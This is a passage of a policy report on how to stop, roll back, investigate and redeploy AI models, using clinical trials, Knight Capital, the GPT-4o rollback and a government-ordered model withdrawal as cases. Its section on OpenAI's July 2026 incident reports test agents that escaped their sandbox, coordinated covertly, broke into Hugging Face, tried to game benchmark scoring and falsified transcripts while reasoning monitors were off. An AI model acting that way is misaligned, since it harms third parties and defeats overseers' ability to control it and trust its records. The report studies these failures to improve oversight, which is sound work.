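| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.000005 | 0.008 | 0.041 |
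| Haybittle–Peto | 0.001 | 0.001 | about 0.05 |

Many trials use the O'Brien–Fleming rule because early results swing widely and stopping on them tends to exaggerate a treatment's benefit. The rule would suit the medicine assistant badly because a faulty update reaches every user within days, so the company most needs a sensitive rule in the weeks after a release. A constant limit, as in Pocock's rule, is a better starting point. To keep the chance of a false stop near 5 percent over a 52-week permission, the company would need a limit of 15 or 16.

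Boards monitoring clinical trials often require weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. The Women's Health Initiative tested hormone therapy on 16,608 American women, with a one-sided significance level of 2.5 percent for benefit and 5 percent for harm. In May 2002 its board recommended ending the trial after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5, because breast cancer cases had crossed the limit for harm and the overall risks exceeded the benefits.

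These limits are guidelines, and a board can recommend continuing after the results cross one. Outsiders can be trusted with that discretion more than a company that earns money from every conversation, which is a reason to make the stop automatic for a deployed model. Trials also have a control group, and the medicine company could create one by keeping a random 5 percent of users on the previous version. It could then distinguish a faulty update, which would raise reports only for the new version, from a news story, which would raise them for both.

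### Who may stop the model

Srivastava's rules for systems that could do serious harm require someone other than the business owner to approve the system. Someone other than the business owner should also be able to stop it. At the medicine company, the safety officer on duty should be able to switch the assistant off at three in the morning without phoning the head of sales, and should not risk their job if the alarm turns out to be false. The decision to turn it back on can be slower and involve more people.

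The authority to stop a model is useless if the shutdown mechanism fails, so the company should rehearse a stop and measure the time from the decision to the last answer any user receives. If the model acts through tools, then besides stopping new requests, staff have to cancel queued jobs and revoke the model's passwords and access keys, through a mechanism the model can't control. Srivastava would credit human oversight only after tests in which staff face planted errors at a realistic workload.

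### Narrowing, rolling back and shutting down

The mildest response narrows what the model may do, and the most drastic turns it off. Each needs a different fallback.

| Response | When it fits | Fallback | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the use | Staff know which uses or users the harm comes from | Another way to handle the excluded cases, such as a pharmacist's phone line | The fault affects more uses than staff realize |
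| Roll back to an earlier version | The harm began with an update | An older version that still works with today's data and tools and has a valid permission | The older version has the same fault, or a different one |
| Shut down | Nobody knows the cause, or the harm is severe or fast | A way to do the work without the model, which staff have practiced | People lose a service they depend on |

Restrictions on a model's use have to prevent the behavior that causes harm. Srivastava points out that limiting a system to a percentage of its users limits only the scale of the harm. If an assistant recommends dangerous doses and a company cuts the assistant's audience by 90 percent, the remaining users face the same danger. Refusing all questions about doses would protect them if a filter outside the model enforced the refusal.

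Even a full shutdown stops only new harm. The company still has to warn people who may already have acted on bad advice.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

On the morning of August 1, 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because nothing automatically stopped a faulty program. The program was ordinary software that split customers' stock orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. The function no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more.

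In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. The account that collected these positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. At the average pace, Knight's positions would have passed $2 million within the first second. Senior staff saw them growing on a monitoring screen that showed no limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy.

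Knight's attempted rollback increased the loss. Staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then began running the faulty old function too. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Staff could have disconnected the program without the correct diagnosis that the rollback required.

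An internal system also sent Knight's staff 97 emails about the error between 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, since Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. The emails wouldn't have triggered a harm threshold, because no harm had yet occurred, so a company needs to watch for technical warnings as well.

### The GPT-4o rollback, April 2025

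OpenAI had more time than Knight and used several of the milder responses. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could endanger users' mental health. ChatGPT had about 500 million users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

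By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, first for free users and then for paying users. This took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The episode lasted about five days from the start of the release.

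A threshold based on user ratings would probably not have helped. In a small trial before the release, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive signals. It later called that the wrong decision. Users may well give high ratings to a model that encourages a bad decision, so the count of harms has to include what happens to them afterward.

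OpenAI published no estimate of how many people the update harmed, so nobody can tell whether a stop on Saturday would have been worth the disruption. The rollback shows the value of keeping an old version ready. Changing a large service can take a day, so a company should also have a faster partial measure to use in the meantime.

### Public powers in California and Europe

A company may refuse to stop a profitable model, so some governments have sought the power to force it to. California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to promptly shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It would also have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill required the developer to describe the conditions for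 a shutdown, so the developer would have chosen the threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no shutdown clause.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask providers of general-purpose models for documents and model access, and to fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission cannot shut a model down itself, so a provider that refused would keep running the model and face a fine.

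The Commission is likely to start with talks, since its AI Office has described informal compliance dialogues as its preferred first step. Article 93 lets the Commission accept a provider's commitments, make them binding and close the matter. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, thinks these commitments could be powerful if the Commission uses them early and openly, and warns that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small.

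Dialogue is too slow for an emergency. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes an implementing regulation, in force since August 10, that sets out how the Commission evaluates models and conducts cases that may end in a fine. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the Commission can request measures before it opens such a case. PPC Land reported that a draft went further, with urgent interim orders that could keep a model off the market based on a preliminary finding.

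Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission could open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December over AI agents that hacked Hugging Face and three other companies. These would be the Commission's first major cases.

### The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has already used an export law to force a company to withdraw deployed models. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. On June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either version.

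Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary or set an end date for them, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

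Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw. It added that several weaker models could do the same. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. Both sides had an interest in their version, and the government has published no technical evidence that would settle the matter.

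Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this as recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's older models stayed available. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

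Lutnick partly restored access on June 26, letting named organizations use Mythos 5 and reserving the right to change the list at any time. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day after about 18 days offline.

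In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department may reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Anthropic also added a filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

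The order's legal basis is disputed. Users reach these models over the internet, and Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had consistently not treated such remote access as an export. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress the order had no interagency review and didn't need one. He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks.

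### Why nobody can recall open weights

Anthropic and OpenAI could withdraw their models because both run on servers that the companies control or can cut off. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can delete the original file and end the license, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded, and someone who plans a crime will ignore the license. Users can also retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that OpenAI could not have rolled back its GPT-4o update if the model had been open.

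Developers cannot shut down copies of a model that other people hold, so SB 1047 required shutdown only of copies under the developer's control. The Commission can ask a provider to recall an open model, but the provider can do little beyond removing the download and asking hosting companies to do the same. For open models, the harm threshold therefore has to apply before publication. A developer could offer the model through its own servers for several months, count serious harms and publish the weights only if the count stays below the threshold. This would miss harms that appear only after people remove the safeguards, so the developer should also test versions without safeguards.

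An organization that runs its own copy of a model can still stop using it, but no foreign government can switch that copy off, so a hospital in Lyon may find it more dependable than a model that can be recalled. After the June order, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over American models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

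### Misuse and false reports

Anyone who can trigger a stop can also abuse it. In a typical week the medicine assistant receives 6 serious reports, so a competitor would need to send only 7 convincing fakes to shut it down. Asking the company to verify reports before they count would prevent this, but would also let the company delay or dismiss true ones.

One compromise is for the company to restrict the assistant's use in response to unverified reports and shut it down only for verified ones. A report would count toward a shutdown unless a reviewer outside the business rejected it in writing within two days. For a harm as severe as a death, the company should stop the assistant first and verify the report afterward, because a few hours without the assistant would do much less harm than another death.

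Governments can misuse stop powers to punish a company or favor its rivals. Before June, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that this history led some people to suspect the government was targeting the company. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order "arbitrary". Nobody has shown that the order was retaliation, but it came in a private letter with no published criteria, which makes the suspicion hard to disprove.

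The power to stop a model can also give the government leverage over companies whose models it never stops. Kessler was asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary testing scheme, and answered that companies now know the department has tools to limit the spread of their models.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". To meet that standard, the government would have to publish the threshold in advance, apply it to every developer and give the company the evidence against its model. In an emergency, a full review before the stop would take too long, so the government could stop the model at once and have a court or an independent panel review the order within days.

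An emergency order should also have an expiry date. If the June 12 order had been set to lapse after 14 days, the department would have had until June 26 to justify an extension. Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 that day but left those on Fable 5 in place.

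## Investigating a failure and deciding whether to redeploy

After someone stops a model, the people who depend on it will want it back, often within hours. A post-mortem is a written investigation that establishes what happened, why, and what must change. Its findings should determine whether to redeploy the model and under what conditions.

### The steps, with the triage model

Suppose the hospital redesigns its intake form on a Monday, and oxygen readings now arrive after Triage 2.3 has scored the patient. On Wednesday evening an 83-year-old man with a chest infection gets a score of 7 percent, below the 10 percent threshold. He waits three hours and dies that night. The medical director can't rule out that the score contributed, so the permission ends at once.

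Investigators should preserve the records before anyone repairs the form. They need the archived model, the inputs exactly as the model received them, the software settings and the notes from the shift. The patient's file isn't enough, because by Thursday it contains an oxygen reading that the model never received.

They then build a timeline with one column for what happened and another for what staff knew at the time. Without the second column, they could easily blame the nurse for ignoring a reading that had not yet appeared on the screen.

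The investigators next separate the trigger from the conditions that let it do harm. The trigger was the new form, and it could do harm because the model gives a score even without an oxygen reading and nobody rechecks waiting patients who scored low. If the hospital only restores the old form, a broken sensor could cause the same failure. The investigators can test their explanation by running the archived model again with the reading filled in. If the score rises from 7 to 22 percent, the missing reading explains the low score. If it stays at 7 percent, they have to look for another cause.

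They also have to find out why earlier checks missed the problem. In this case the auditor had tested the model mostly on completed records, in which staff had filled in the late readings. The hospital counted missing readings only once a week, and the form was two days old. The model card had listed the weakness as a known failure.

Each change then needs an owner, a date and a test. "Improve data quality" lacks all three, so the hospital might instead write, "By March 14, the head of IT will block scores for patients without a reading, and the auditor will confirm this on 60 test cases." Finally, the hospital publishes the report without the patient's details, so that other hospitals can look for the same fault. Legally required incident reports may be due long before the post-mortem is ready.

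### What Anthropic's tests missed in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models. The first, which appeared on August 5, sent 0.8 percent of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour 16 percent of requests were misdirected. That change triggered most of the harm, which the earlier bug had made possible.

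Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks, and tested changes on small groups of users first. The evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and the results were noisy. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms.

An example with invented figures shows how hard the first bug was to detect. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly, but only 40 percent when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.32 points. A company would have to compare two runs of about 250,000 questions each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5 percent significance level. If 16 percent are misrouted, the score falls by 6.4 points and about 700 questions per run are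 enough. Even with enough questions, the test works only if they pass through the same servers as users' requests. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

The harm was also uneven, which an average doesn't show. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, and their follow-up messages were likely to go to the same wrong server.

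A workaround had been hiding one of the other bugs. Engineers added it in December 2024 for a fault in how the models choose words. They removed it in August, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed the deeper bug. The post-mortem explains this candidly, but it lists the planned improvements without owners or dates, so outsiders can't tell whether any are late.

### OpenAI's account of the July 2026 break-in

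In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym when agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. These dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Communicated through an unapproved message board and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this |
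| June 27 | Probed the research network | After an alert, on-call staff traced the activity to a test and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded a shared internal service until it failed | Responders found signs of a serious compromise, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests |
| July 8 | Regained internet access | Did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
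| July 16–17 | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer after it announced a break-in |
| July 19 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| July 20–21 | Lost access as OpenAI shut the tests down | Linked its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and announced it publicly |

Before the tests restarted on July 7, the responders had closed the route they knew about, but the conditions behind the failure remained. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and the agents rarely gave up on a task. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on July 6, which might have suggested that the repair worked, but the agents found another way out about a day after the tests resumed.

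Responders identified the message board on June 27, but OpenAI writes that its existence was "not apparent" to the leaders handling the July 5 incident, so the people who could have connected the warnings did not have all of them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter summary published the same day, leaves out the June 27 alert.

OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI tuned those monitors to this kind of behavior after the break-in, so the result doesn't show how well they would catch a different failure.

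The model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A rule that applies only to deployment would not have covered it, even though it harmed another company.

### What METR could and could not establish

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine the incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and that they took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

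OpenAI gave the investigators the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, and had to ask for data instead of retrieving it themselves.

Investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents could already produce the answers to their tasks. Their logged reasoning suggests they attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked, so they could make those answers look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scoring never ran the check they were trying to defeat.

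The technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions online, while OpenAI's shorter summary is closer to METR's account. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would help against agents that try to steal them but not against agents that already have them. Those agents need tasks they can solve, or a way to stop without penalty when they can't.

For the first two visits, METR worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. When METR objected that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much larger one. METR then drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each. It concluded that its dataset included the agents behind well over 95 percent of the messages, though parts of many transcripts were missing. Any investigator who depends on a company for records could use the same check.

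Agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, and METR could not rule out subtler changes. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. About 5 percent of the attacking agents had been instances of that model, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

The most important gaps came from the agreed scope, which excluded how the behavior arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, how OpenAI had responded, and whether its planned changes would help. METR had wanted investigations to cover some of these questions, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months. METR also did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI's own account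 of what staff knew in May, why they let the June test continue, and why they restarted in July. Advisers hired by OpenAI helped validate that account.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a description of the scope and terms. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. But METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but this admission is direct evidence that relying on a developer's goodwill can affect a report.

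A company's own report can cover more than an outsider's. OpenAI could trace events across systems that METR never saw, and it admitted several mistakes that METR had no mandate to look for. The best arrangement is probably for the company to write its own account quickly and for an outsider to check it, including the parts about management.

### Naming people and roles

Many engineers argue that a post-mortem should not blame individuals. If the hospital punishes the employee who changed the intake form, the next person who makes a mistake has a reason to hide it, and investigators lose their best witness. Dismissing the employee would also leave the model giving scores without oxygen readings. People who know the outcome tend to overestimate how obvious the danger was beforehand.

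The objection to reports that avoid blame is that they can protect people who deserve it, particularly senior ones. A phrase such as "the process lacked clarity" may hide an executive's refusal to pay for monitoring. OpenAI's report attributes the June 27 advice to "on-call response staff". Leaving out their names seems right, but the report also gives no reason for the advice, so readers can't tell whether the staff misjudged the alert or followed a bad rule.

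A post-mortem can avoid this by linking each important decision to a role and stating what the person in that role knew, what authority they had, and who set their budget and deadline. A chief executive can still be identified by their role, which is appropriate for someone with that much power. Concealment, recklessness and deliberate harm belong in a separate disciplinary or legal process. Aviation's "just culture" makes a similar distinction between honest mistakes and gross negligence.

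### Separating the investigator from the regulator

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. Congress made the board fully independent in the 1970s, partly because a regulator may have contributed to an accident by approving a bad design or ignoring a warning. Manufacturers and airlines supply technical experts, but the board writes the conclusions.

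This independence lets the board disagree openly with the FAA. The German aviation site airliners.de reports in *NTSB stuft FAA-Reaktion auf Sicherheitsempfehlungen nach Reagan-Kollision als unzureichend ein* that the board rated as inadequate the FAA's response to the recommendations it made after the fatal collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport. However, the board can't order the changes it recommends.

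Even in aviation, which has a mature investigation system, countries publish final reports for only about half of the accidents investigated under international rules, according to Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026). The usual explanation is a shortage of expert staff, and some cases are politically sensitive. Final reports are generally due within a year, but a developer may replace an AI model several times in that period. The preliminary report, which aviation investigators typically publish after about 30 days, would be a more useful template for AI.

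Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that after the July break-in, experts called for a similar body for AI, in the form of a new federal investigative agency. A commenter on the LessWrong version of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticized OpenAI's terms and suggested that the law should force companies to accept investigators after sufficiently severe incidents. Under such a law, investigators would not need an invitation, but the new agency would compete for the few people qualified to audit AI.

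### Why companies publish little

A good post-mortem tells the public which warnings a company missed, and a plaintiff can use them to argue that the harm was foreseeable. Two weeks after OpenAI published its report, Solender and Curi reported a Republican-led Senate investigation (*Scoop*, 2026). California sued in November, and its attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

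California's complaint is partly that OpenAI disclosed too little, although other companies may conclude that they should publish less. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted documents. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

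Legal caution can affect how a company investigates a failure and how it words its report. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, but writes in its shorter summary that they "should" have. "Should" comes closer to admitting fault, though nobody outside OpenAI knows whether lawyers influenced the wording. OpenAI also hired some of its outside experts to assist its lawyers, which can make it easier to keep findings confidential.

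Aviation offers a partial solution. US law keeps the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) out of lawsuits for damages, but plaintiffs can still use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI could keep a company's analysis of a failure out of lawsuits if the company gives an independent investigator all the relevant records. The rule should not protect the company from losing permission to deploy the model, and the family of a patient who died should still be able to get the logs.

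### What the findings should change

The hospital learns very little if it files the report and switches the model back on under the old documents. The invented death should change all four documents and rules that govern the triage model.

| What changes | Before the death | After the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Lists missing oxygen readings as a known failure | Excludes patients without a reading and records the death and its cause |
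| Tests | Use completed patient records | Use only the data available at the moment of scoring |
| Harm threshold | One death ends the permission | Two near misses in a week also suspend it |
| Expiry date | 12 months after the last test data | Three months after the new test data, or sooner if the intake form changes |

A near miss here is a patient whom the hospital left waiting but whose score would have exceeded 10 percent if it had included a late oxygen reading. Counting these patients gives the hospital a chance to stop the model before anyone dies. The first term is shorter because the investigation showed that the hospital understood the model less well than it thought.

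Sometimes the investigation will find that the model did not cause the failure. If the man's nurse had ignored the score and called a doctor at once, but no doctor had been free, the cause would have been a staffing shortage, and the model's permission could resume with its original end date.

### A checklist for return to service

The department that wants the model back should have to supply the evidence below. The committee that grants permissions should decide whether to redeploy it, with advice from an auditor who was not involved in the repair.

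| Condition for return | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Investigators understand the cause | The archived model repeats the failure on the preserved inputs, and stops when they correct the suspected cause |
| The repair works | Someone who did not write it reruns the failed cases and close variants, and reports the counts |
| The repair has broken nothing else | Results of the full test before and after, including cases that earlier repairs were meant to handle |
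| The underlying conditions are gone | A test with a different trigger, such as an unplugged oxygen sensor |
| Monitoring would catch a repeat | A replay of the incident through the live monitor, with the time until a person responds |
| Someone can stop the model | A named person on every shift and a timed rehearsal |
| The repair is in place everywhere | A version check at every site and on every platform |
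| The people affected know | A list of everyone the fault may have harmed, with a record of who has contacted them |
| The documents are current | The revised model card, tests, harm threshold and expiry date, signed and dated |
| Remaining doubts are on record | A list of open questions, any dissent, and the reasons for returning anyway |

The number of test cases should match the claim. By the 3/*n* rule, sixty cases without a failure support a claim that the repaired model fails less than 5 percent of the time. That is enough for a simple block on missing readings, which should work every time. The same sixty cases would be very weak evidence about agents that search for a way around the repair, so a developer would also need skilled attackers to try to defeat it.

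OpenAI's July 7 restart would have failed at least two of these conditions, because the agents still had reasons to look for a way out and the reasoning monitors were still off. OpenAI now requires those monitors for all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On July 19, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests.

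The version check can be easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its public status page, marked the 2025 incident as resolved on September 17. The post-mortem it linked to described the routing repair as still being rolled out to Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude. The bug had affected few requests there, but a customer who read only the notice could have assumed the repair was complete.

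Sometimes investigators never reproduce the failure. Anthropic suspected that one of its three bugs had affected Sonnet 4 but could not confirm it, and reversed the change there anyway. The hospital could likewise go back to an earlier version with a valid permission. If it has none, then for the first month the committee could let the score move patients up the queue but not down, and have a nurse recheck everyone who has waited more than an hour.

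## What happened where audit or expiry was missing

Several well-documented systems gave wrong answers or harmed people while operating without an audit, an expiry date or both. These cases allow a rough test of the argument for requiring both. Most were investigated because they had failed, so they can't show how often unaudited systems fail. Some of the systems used only simple arithmetic, which few people would now call AI, but the same conditions could have applied to them.

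### Google Flu Trends had outside checks and no end date

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many people were seeing a doctor with flu symptoms. Google launched it in November 2008 and later extended it to more than 25 countries. Its US estimates came out about two weeks before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). To build it, engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points and kept 45 terms. With so many candidates, some terms match by chance or only because they peak in winter, as flu does, so the engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball.

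Anyone could compare Google Flu Trends' estimates with the CDC's weekly figures. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) did so and found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. In the 2011–12 season they exceeded the true level by more than half. The error became widely known only in February 2013, when the journal *Nature* reported that Google was predicting more than double the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the CDC reported. Google revised the model that autumn, but a follow-up by the same team was titled *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*. Google stopped publishing the estimates in August 2015.

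A yearly expiry date would probably have exposed the problem sooner. If permission had lapsed each summer unless the model passed a test on the season just ended, the model would have failed in summer 2012, at least six months before the *Nature* report. The test would have cost almost nothing. Lazer and colleagues showed that repeating the CDC's figure from two weeks earlier gave an average error of 0.311 percentage points, against 0.486 for Google's model. Combining the two cut the error to 0.232, and they wrote that with such information the service "could have largely healed itself".

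Outsiders could measure the error in Google Flu Trends' estimates but couldn't trace its cause, because Google never released the search terms. Nobody has documented an injury from the wrong estimates, and health officials could still use the CDC's case counts. The service barely qualifies as high-impact. The first Epic sepsis model is a more serious example of review without expiry, since more than 100 organizations still used it four years after the critical Michigan study.

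### Local Law 144 set an expiry date for hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. As written, this is a strict sunset clause. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

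The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and race. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 percent divided by 50 percent, or 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though it doesn't by itself prove discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.4 under that law as long as the tool is audited every year and the employer publishes the number. Other laws determine whether the ratio itself is acceptable.

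Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same product, the law can therefore cover one that gives the score slightly more weight than the interview but not one that weighs them equally.

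*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, describes the effect of this in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined applicant might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

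The 95 percent of employers for which no audit was found may not have broken the law. They may use no such tool, may have decided that their tool isn't covered, or may have put the report where nobody could find it. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't.

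Some employers probably hid bad results. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market would fall below that level. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers had a financial incentive to withhold bad results, because the maximum fine is $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 over a year, and Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more.

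### What the published audits contained

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. In this larger set, 53 percent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios and is included in the 53 percent if any one of them is below 0.8, so this result conflicts less with the earlier study than it seems to.

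The expiry rule had little visible effect. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, which would be legal, but outsiders couldn't tell. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the year before. Several employers or auditors replaced the old report with the new one at the same address. Without version numbers, readers couldn't tell whether the tool had changed between audits.

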